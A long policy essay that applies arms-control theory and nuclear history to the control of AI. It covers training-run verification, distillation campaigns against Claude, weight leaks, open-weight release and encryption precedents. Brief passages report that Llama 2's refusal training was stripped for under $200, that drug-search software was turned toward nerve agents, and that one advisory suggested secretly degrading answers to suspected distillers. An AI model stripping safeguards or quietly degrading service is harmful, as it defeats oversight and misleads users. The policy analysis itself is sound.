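In Vaynman and Volpe's theory of arms control, states need enough information to catch each other cheating but don't want to reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. They argue that how hard it is to do both depends on two properties of the technology.

They call one of these distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It has four attributes:

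- Physical properties. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while a germ grown for a weapon looks the same as one grown for a vaccine.
- The development process. Some weapons need their own equipment and production methods, and others come off the same line as civilian goods.
- Doctrine and deployment. By the 1970s the superpowers kept their long-range missiles in buried silos and launched their space rockets from well-known sites above ground.
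- Conversion speed. The longer it takes to turn a civilian asset into a military one, the more time others have to notice.

When dangerous uses of AI are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, states struggle to detect violations of an agreement. A government can do prohibited work openly and claim it is commercial, so its rivals need either better spies or more intrusive inspections.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Its two attributes are pervasiveness and marginal cost, which matters because technologies that are cheap to make and run spread into more uses. High integration creates a disclosure problem. Suppose two countries ban armed drones and let each other's inspectors into civilian drone factories. The inspectors will learn how the other country makes all its drones, where to bomb in a war, and perhaps how a commercial rival designs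 its batteries. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Artillery, for example, is used throughout armies but has few civilian uses besides setting off avalanches.

Combining the two properties gives four situations. The table shows the main obstacle in each and how many of Vaynman and Volpe's historical cases belong there.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
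|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles (2 cases). Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspectors may learn too much (16 cases). Example: warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Inspectors must look closely (6 cases). Example: nuclear technology | Inspectors must look closely and may learn too much (5 cases). Example: satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" and expect arms control to fail there.

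### Twenty-four technologies

To test the theory, they tried to list every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, and used histories of failed talks to find cases where states negotiated but reached no agreement. The final list has 24 technologies, five of which changed so much over time that they count twice, making 29 cases.

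Rockets, one of the five, are probably the best evidence for the theory. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. The Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and missiles had moved into silos. American intelligence could easily tell them apart, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. The two sides then agreed on limits in the SALT treaties. Better satellite cameras helped, but Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 intelligence estimate that credited the differences between the rockets themselves.

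Dangerous uses of satellites became harder to separate from ordinary ones over time. In the 1960s satellites were few and simple, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspection. Then engineers developed spacecraft that could dock with one another. A craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it, and by then armies and companies relied on satellites for many things. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviets kept asking to put the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but couldn't find a way to prove that it was harmless. They also feared what Soviet inspectors might learn from American satellites.

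The United States and the Soviet Union signed a missile treaty in June 1979 and another, with very intrusive inspections, in 1987. So bad relations between them can't fully explain why they failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons.

The other cases mostly fit. The dead zone also contains cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. States reached one significant agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no working system of verification. Where a technology is widely used but easy to recognise, states often found ways to limit what inspectors saw. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go. Results are mixed for technologies with few uses that are hard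 to tell apart. States agreed on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons but not on early rockets or hypersonic vehicles.

Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters when all else is equal. The balance of power, domestic politics and lack of interest can all prevent an agreement that the technology would allow. Vaynman and Volpe also did their own scoring of both the technologies and the obstacles, and five cases are limited evidence for ruling out agreements on a whole category of technology.

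They nonetheless expect attempts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian systems will look alike from outside because the differences are in the code. Checking would mean examining how the systems work, and governments will refuse to allow that because the same methods are used throughout the rest of their armed forces and economies.

This may be right, but AI is not among the 24 technologies Vaynman and Volpe tested. They left out components such as semiconductors, means of production such as high-performance computers, and "enablers" such as electricity, because none of these is a weapon by itself. AI is an enabler in this sense. They had good reason to exclude such technologies. Nearly all are widely used, their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and states have not limited them. Including them would have made the theory look stronger than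 it is, because in most of those cases governments never had much reason to want limits. The verdict on AI therefore extends the theory to a kind of technology that Vaynman and Volpe did not test.

Vaynman and Volpe also overstate how little states have done about these technologies. Between 1949 and 1994 the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to restrict sales of strategic goods, including advanced computers, to Communist countries. They count the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, as arms control, so CoCom should probably count too.

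### Why states let nuclear inspectors in

Nuclear technology does badly on all four attributes of distinguishability. A plant that enriches uranium to the 3–5% needed for most power stations can keep enriching it until it is usable in a bomb. Peaceful and military programmes take the same steps until someone builds the weapon itself, which a country with a stockpile of the right material can do quickly. William Foster, the chief American negotiator of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admitted that he could not define every activity that should be banned. The treaty therefore bans making or acquiring the weapon but lets countries without one do nearly everything else if they accept safeguards. These are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that civil material stays in civil use.

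Governments could tolerate these inspections because inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's strength. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal reactor technology, but they didn't think the inspectors would learn anything about their tanks. They also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

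### Dangerous, safe and denatured

In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sought a better safeguard than inspection by looking for activities that could not physically help anyone make a bomb, whatever the operator intended. It readily classed radioactive tracers and small research reactors as safe. It considered power stations "more marginal" and classed them as safe only because of denaturing.

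Denaturing means mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element are chemically identical, so ordinary chemistry can't separate them, and a government would need a plant like those at Oak Ridge to do it. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel of one power station might need two or three years to turn it into a small number of bombs. Time magazine called this claim the "heart & soul" of the report.

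Project scientists soon qualified the claim about denaturing. Groves gathered twelve of them, including Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg, and the State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April as a supplement to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They thought that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, but only months if the plant already existed. Nobody could therefore count on even a year's warning unless they were reasonably sure that no such plant was hidden. The scientists added that some denatured material could still explode, though much less powerfully. In June, Baruch told the United Nations that the public seemed to overestimate denaturing as a safety measure.

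Experience with plutonium further weakened the hope of denaturing nuclear fuel. Plutonium from a power station contains a good deal of plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early, but this does not make it unusable in a bomb, as a denaturant would. In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made from "reactor-grade" plutonium, a test it disclosed in 1977. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) concludes that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used in a bomb. Even if the chain reaction started at the worst possible moment, a simple bomb would have the force of a thousand tons of TNT or more and would destroy everything within about a third of the distance that the Hiroshima bomb did.

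The 1962 test is weaker evidence than it sounds that reactor-grade plutonium can make a weapon. Jones (2013) points out that the government has never published the exact plutonium mixture, and that in 1962 anything with more than 7% plutonium-240 would have counted as reactor-grade. Jones adds that American designers didn't need to test every mixture to know that such material could make a weapon.

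Denaturing works better for uranium, since power-station fuel can't explode without further enrichment. But centrifuges, which began replacing gaseous diffusion in the 1970s, made enrichment cheaper and easier, and reactors turn some of their uranium fuel into plutonium.

AI companies try something similar when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. In an open-weight model, this training is much easier to undo than anything the consultants had in mind. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the refusals from one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200 of computing. They needed no special plant, and nobody could have spotted the work from outside. A company can enforce refusals better if it keeps its weights secret, but not against someone who steals them.

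### The parts of AI

"AI" covers several things that belong in different places in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and is very poorly suited to inspection. The same file can serve civilians or soldiers with only a change of instructions, and an inspector who copied the weights could run the model.

Some military uses of AI are easier for outsiders to observe than others. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), note that other ships can observe how an unmanned warship behaves near them, but that no adversary can see whether a government uses AI in its nuclear command system. Where the software is hidden, they suggest limiting something outsiders can see. A government worried about swarms of intelligent drones could propose a ban on all small armed drones, including those without AI. Cold War negotiators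 similarly banned whole classes of missile because checking whether each one carried a nuclear warhead would have been harder.

Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Little other computing looks like this, so a large run stands out, although its purpose may not be obvious. Only a handful of companies and governments can afford one. The largest training runs resemble nuclear technology in both respects, but an inspector could learn less from them because the resulting model may be used across much of the economy.

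Large data centres are easy to find because they need land, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity, but it is much harder to find out what happens inside them.

### One cluster in one week

Suppose a company runs 100,000 AI chips in one building. For a week, 60,000 of them train its next commercial model and 25,000 process customers' requests. Another 10,000 screen possible drugs for a pharmaceutical firm, and the last 5,000 run the company's current model over satellite photographs for a defence ministry.

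A foreign analyst with satellite photographs can find a data center and estimate its capacity from the cooling equipment, but the building looks the same whatever the chips are doing. With detailed electricity readings, she can probably also tell that a large training run is under way. The chips in such a run compute and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while the power used to answer customers' requests follows the working day. A drug screening or military job is probably too small to pick out.

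An inspector inside the building could do better by measuring the traffic between the chips. The training chips exchange data constantly as one large group, so he could count them and estimate the size of the run. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the calculation is

60,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

At this rate, the run would take about seven weeks to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the withdrawn 2025 export rule. So the inspector could check a limit on the run's size if he could leave a meter behind or come back often enough. He still wouldn't know what the new model would be used for, and the company might not know either, since the defence ministry could become a customer next year.

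Telling the drug research from the military analysis is harder. The drug project uses twice as many chips, so any limit low enough to catch the military job would catch the drug research too. The inspector would have to look at the pharmaceutical firm's molecules and the ministry's photographs, which neither customer would want.

Even the data might not show whether a use is dangerous. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described changing drug-search software to reward toxic molecules instead of penalising them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. An inspector watching the cluster would have seen a drug company's program processing the company's data.

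Once an inspector leaves, an operator can move chips from one job to another with a few commands. Inspectors in Germany after the First World War faced a slower version of this problem. They had to tell general machinery from machinery for making weapons in a country with about 7,000 factories, many of which could produce both military and civilian goods. One firm, Rheinmetall, disguised its artillery production as railway work. The inspectors responded by returning repeatedly without warning. Germany accepted this because it had lost the war, but no government has that kind of power over the United States or China.

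### The case against any control

The argument that nobody can control a general-purpose technology has several premises, and most of its proponents rely on more than one of them.

1. AI is in use almost everywhere, so governments can't ban it. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization".
2. The same systems do dangerous and ordinary work, so governments can't ban the dangerous ones alone.
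3. AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, describe the nuclear regime as a cartel that works because few countries can get plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent, but smugglers move them, Chinese firms may learn to make the best ones, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.
4. The military value of AI grows by degrees, so there is no obvious point at which to stop a country.
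5. Developers make money by spreading their models, and free models only slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. Controlling the leaders would therefore achieve little.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that governments should set standards for particular uses of AI, as aviation and drug regulators do in their fields, and stop looking for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

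Governments can't ban AI, but they may still be able to ban some things made with it, as Lamberth and Scharre show from the industrial revolution. European powers signed arms agreements in 1868, 1899, 1907, 1922, 1930 and 1936 that restricted poison gas, exploding bullets, submarines and bombing from the air, but not chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Many of the rules failed, though seldom because the restricted weapons were hard to identify. Submarines had to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which left them exposed to even a lightly armed one. The ban on gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters. More recently, states banned lasers designed to blind people, whatever their power, and this ban has held so far.

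Enriched uranium is a manufactured product, like an advanced chip, and the knowledge of how to make it has also leaked. Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb despite international controls. Controls on chips can tolerate more leakage than controls on uranium, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of working chips, while a smuggler with enough uranium for one bomb has already done most of the harm. Controls on model weights can tolerate very little leakage, because a thief needs only one copy.

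Free models are probably good enough for most uses, which helps explain why controls on ordinary business software would be pointless. This reasoning is less persuasive for the few abilities that alarm governments most, because a model that nearly works may pose none of the danger of one that does.

### Limiting a few abilities or the largest runs

So most serious proposals leave nearly all of AI alone. In one approach, governments would test new models for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and restrict the models that have them. Another approach is to supervise all training runs above a certain size, whoever conducts them. Lamberth and Scharre think that control over computing power works best at the training stage, because training a model takes far more of it than using the finished model does.

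A size limit, like the uranium monopoly proposed in 1946, would spare inspectors from having to prove that an activity is military. If every run above the threshold needs supervision, any unsupervised run above it is a violation. This avoids much of the detection problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. A size limit also fits the risks better than a line between military and civilian uses would, since a commercial model could escape its makers' control, while a military system that schedules truck repairs poses little threat.

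But size is an unreliable sign of danger, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance on an image recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If language models improved at that pace, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.6 × 10^25 two years from now, roughly what the imaginary cluster can do in a week. A fixed threshold would miss it. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to supervise more companies, including many whose models were harmless.

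Testing for abilities avoids this difficulty but has others. Useful and dangerous abilities often come together. A model that finds software flaws for its owner to repair will find the same flaws for an attacker. Testers can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because someone else might bring it out with better questions or further training. A developer can also change the software after inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre discuss devices that would report any change to a military system, and warn that a routine update just before a war might look like cheating.

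Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour, since others can often see what a system does even when they can't see how it works. States could agree not to use AI against hospitals or electricity grids, for example, and judge one another by results. Vaynman and Volpe concede that states would learn of a violation only after the damage. Governments might accept that for a brief power cut, but would be unlikely to accept it for an engineered pandemic.

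Any of these lines would do more harm to existing businesses than the one proposed in 1946. The consultants could assign dangerous atomic activities to an international monopoly because nobody was yet selling atomic power. The largest AI training runs produce the models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell, so a limit on them would restrict the companies' main business, and inspectors checking compliance would see trade secrets. The nuclear regime could also leave most of industry alone without much loss of security. An equally narrow AI regime could do the same only if dangerous abilities remained limited to models above the threshold for some time.

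Advanced capabilities may not stay confined to closed models for long. Lamberth and Scharre found that open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months, respectively. A limit on large training runs would therefore have to bind developers who give their models away, the leading ones being Chinese, as well as those who sell access.

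## Secrecy, publication and paid access

A country can trade a technological lead for international rules only while it still has the lead. Published research and spying both helped the Soviet Union catch up on the atomic bomb. AI companies' rivals can use both too, and can also hire the companies' staff, or pay to use a model and train their own on its answers. Some developers release their models' weights for free.

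### How knowledge of the bomb spread

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep nuclear research secret before any government had a bomb programme. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish experiments on whether a splitting uranium atom releases spare neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar work in New York, reluctantly agreed to hold back his results. Joliot-Curie refused, and his team published in March and again in April. Two days after the April paper appeared, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the prospect of a new explosive.

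Szilard's plan needed every laboratory to cooperate, so one refusal ended it. Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. In 1940 he persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. A German experiment wrongly suggested that it wouldn't, and the Germans relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Historians disagree about how much the error mattered. American journals also began holding back papers on uranium. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

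Groves divided the Manhattan Project into compartments, so that people learned only what they needed for their jobs. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making. But at Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on letting the scientists discuss each other's work, because they could not design the bomb otherwise. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, who gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

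The US government published an outline of the project on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had asked Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write it, partly so that everyone who had worked on the bomb would know what they could discuss publicly. The Smyth Report left out the design of the weapon, but it described the methods that had worked for separating uranium and making plutonium. This was valuable to a country without the resources to try every possible method, and the Soviet government printed about 30,000 copies in Russian.

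Even with all this knowledge, Soviet scientists needed uranium, and in 1945 they had very little. A Soviet team in occupied Germany found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, thought saved about a year. The find may therefore have helped the project about as much as the spies did. The American consultants of 1946 had similarly concluded that international control should focus on material. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, traces their plan to Oppenheimer's belief that international control needed a basis other than secrecy. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although the knowledge of how to build them spread quickly, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out.

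### Ideas, staff and stolen files

AI companies publish far more than General Groves let Manhattan Project scientists publish. Nearly all of today's language models descend from the transformer, a design that eight Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. All eight later left the company, and most founded start-ups. California generally doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, so researchers can take what they know to another company. Some also take documents, which they are not supposed to do. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology firms.

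Releasing a product can also show competitors that a method works, even if the company hides the details. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid most of the reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published the method. DeepSeek may have had more than the idea to work from. According to Just Security, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

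Stolen weights would be worse for a company than stolen documents, because the thief would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, needed four more years to build the plants and the weapon after Fuchs handed over the bomb's design. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week one of the recipients, or somebody close to them, had posted the weights on a public forum.

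### Training on a rival's answers

A company that sells access to a model has to let customers see the model's answers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, explains that a rival can use another company's outputs at several stages of training.

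Step-by-step reasoning and grades are often more useful outputs than plain answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked the company's Claude models to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek examples of how to reason. It also had Claude grade answers against a checklist. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

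Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other American developers made similar complaints that month. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo about DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*.

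Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The operators used nearly 25,000 accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Such a campaign is hard to spot because each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day over the 45 days, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of variations on one question.

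Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so these customers came through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones. Lawfare describes dealers who make fake identity documents and, if those fail, travel to poor countries to recruit real people to pass the checks in person. Many of their customers are not AI developers, so the trade would probably survive even if every Chinese laboratory stopped distilling.

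On 8 September three US security agencies accused six companies of such campaigns: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They also suggested that American companies should secretly give worse answers to customers they suspect of distillation. A customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why.

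China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The technique is common, and some prominent American developers run their products on Chinese open models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). But the makers of those models invited people to use them, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their outputs to train competitors. Even so, the legal case against distillation is weak, because it is not illegal in itself and American export controls don't cover it, even when it is unauthorised and large-scale (Osmonbekov, 2026).

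Outsiders can't check the account records behind these accusations, and Anthropic openly supports the chip controls that its findings help justify. But there is independent evidence that the practice is widespread. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used those to further train an Alibaba model. An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers doing the same with outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic.

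It is much less clear how far distillation has helped China catch up. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and algorithms. Distillation probably can't replace ordinary training, because it supplies far less data. If each of Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the total would be about 29 billion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, more than a thousand times as many. But a small number of well-chosen examples can teach a model a skill that its basic training has nearly given it, and customers pay for skills such as programming.

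The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. If they are right, followers can use distillation to get closer to the leader but not to overtake it, and they would slow down too if the leader stopped releasing better models.

### Releasing the weights

Companies that release their models' weights usually do so for commercial reasons. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta did not want to depend on a rival's closed model and, unlike OpenAI, did not rely on selling access to models for revenue. Outside programmers improve a free model and build tools for it. A young company can gain a reputation by releasing one. Foreign customers unwilling to send their data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on their own machines. Releasing weights also hurts competitors that charge for similar models. But a developer's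 interests can change, and Meta now keeps its best models closed.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) contrasts this with nuclear technology, where other countries can easily notice reactors, fuel or centrifuges crossing a border. A file of weights can reach thousands of computers in a day. A licensing agency could order Moonshot to stop offering one of its Kimi models, but copies on other people's machines would keep working.

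Distillation and open release harm a leader more when combined. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot had released K3 as an open-weight model the week before. If Kratsios is right, some abilities that Anthropic sold only to approved customers became free to everyone, including people whom neither Anthropic nor the Chinese government would have chosen to supply. Yet Kratsios objected only to the covert copying. The administration still supports open-weight models, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains, so it has no general policy of keeping abilities closed that it could offer to extend to other countries.

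### Born secret

The US government had an unusually strong law against publishing information about nuclear weapons. Lawyers call restricted data under this law, the Atomic Energy Act, "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

In 1979 the government used the born-secret doctrine against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine that wanted to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. In March a federal judge blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. In the following months, a researcher found reports with similar information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, and a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case in September,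 and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ever ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

The article did not lead to new hydrogen bombs, because a reader would still have needed plutonium, enriched uranium and extensive testing. The government could tolerate the spread of the knowledge as long as it and its allies controlled the materials. Controls on chips similarly limit who can train a model from published ideas, but they do little to limit who can use a model that someone else has trained and released.

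### The defeat of encryption controls

Encryption is a closer precedent for AI than the bomb, because it is also software that businesses wanted to sell. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government classed it as a munition during the Cold War, and American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. In the 1990s ordinary companies began to need encryption, because customers would not enter credit card numbers on an insecure website.

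For several years, American companies could generally export encryption products only if they used weak keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, which is few enough for a computer to try them all. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, did this in eight days in August 1995, using spare time on about 120 computers. Netscape's American customers could have 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values, and its foreign customers knew they were getting the weaker version. By 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreigners.

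Meanwhile, programmers were publishing encryption code. Phil Zimmermann wrote an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules did not cover books, so MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a program of his own, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. An appeals panel upheld the ruling in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The Clinton administration dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000, before the rehearing.

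AI controls face similar pressures. Companies want foreign sales, foreign competitors offer alternatives, and a developer who wants to publish weights can cite Bernstein's case. A court might not follow it, because people can learn how a program works by reading its source code but not by reading a trillion numbers. Even if the government eventually won, the weights might already have spread during the litigation.

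There are two reasons to expect AI controls to last longer than the encryption rules did. First, a competent programmer could rewrite PGP from a description, whereas a company that reads about a frontier model still needs a data centre to make one. Second, the American software industry largely united against the encryption rules, while today's AI industry is divided. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit commercially from secrecy and want the government to help them stop rivals from copying their models. This makes them likely allies on controls against distillation and theft, but less so on controls over what they may sell.

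### What companies keep to themselves

Closed developers have become more secretive as AI has become more valuable. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, the hardware it used or how it trained the model, citing competition as well as safety. Companies also use models internally before they sell them. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release anything that capable for months. Comparing products on sale can therefore understate a company's lead, and a foreign government has no reliable way to find out the lead's true size.

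Anthropic tried a limited release in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair widely used programs before attackers had a comparable tool. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned on 30 September that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Mythos in hacking ability. Defenders therefore had less than six months to use Mythos before a rival had something similar, which may be enough time to fix many important flaws but is too short to negotiate a treaty.

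The lead between countries is about the same size. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from test scores that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The United States and the Soviet Union took almost three years to get from their first drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a text they could sign. If an American negotiator offered to share or withhold a particular model, the other side would probably have one as good long before a treaty was signed.

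An AI developer that loses its advantage in one model can regain it with the next, whereas the atomic monopoly could end only once. The United States could therefore remain three months ahead for years. Such a lead is still worth something in a negotiation, but the United States would have to base its offer on future models.

### Secrecy and trust

So far this favours secrecy, since leaks shorten the time a leader has for bargaining. But Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy also did a lot of damage in the 1940s. Their main example is the estimate of how long the American monopoly would last. From November 1945, Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was counting partly on an American programme to buy up the world's uranium, which he treated as a state secret, so few people could examine his reasoning. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Szilard expected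 a Soviet bomb much sooner, but the project's compartmentalisation kept them from arguing their case widely. Truman believed Groves, so he had little reason to give up a monopoly that he expected to last a generation.

Secrecy also confused the American armed forces. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were.

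The public knew even less, which made people easier to frighten. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway. Support for international control fell after newspapers reported on Soviet atomic spies in February 1946. By October 1947 about 60% of the public believed the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity, almost two years before it tested one. Groves had made the opposite error, and both errors made it harder to win support for a compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps diplomacy, because leaders can privately make conciliatory offers that voters would punish, as Richard Nixon did with China.

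No AI executive has the control over information that Groves had. Thousands of customers test each new model, rival laboratories publish comparisons, and anyone can examine an open-weight model. An American official who claimed that China was twenty years behind would not be believed. Commercial development therefore makes it less likely that officials will repeat one of the failures of 1946, overestimating the American lead.

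Hugging Face makes a broader case for openness. Its head, Clément Delangue, told a committee of Congress in 2023 that open models prevent "black box" systems and make companies more accountable. Outside researchers can study how an open model works and look for faults that its developer missed or hid. Delangue has also made an international argument, warning the Security Council about a few companies and countries controlling AI. Countries that can run a capable model themselves have less reason to fear being shut out or to suspect that an American proposal is meant to keep them behind, as the Soviet Union suspected in 1946.

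Once a model's weights are released, its abilities are beyond the reach of any regime, but how much this matters depends on the abilities. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 judging an open model by the danger it adds to what anyone can already do with other tools. By that test, most releases so far have probably done little harm, and an agreement could leave such models alone. But if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, an agreement that came into force a month after its release would be too late. A regime that tolerates open models therefore has to test them before release.

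Secrecy did the most harm in 1946 by hiding the size of the American stockpile and the basis for Groves's forecast. Publishing them would not have taught anyone to build a bomb. Governments could similarly require AI companies to disclose what their unreleased models can do, how large their training runs are and what has gone wrong, while letting them keep their weights and methods secret. Some of these disclosures would still help competitors, as the Smyth Report did and o1 probably did, because developers who know something is possible look harder for a way to do it. The leader would lose some of its head start, but the other side would have a better idea of what it was being asked to give up.

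## Competition between companies and the cost of restraint

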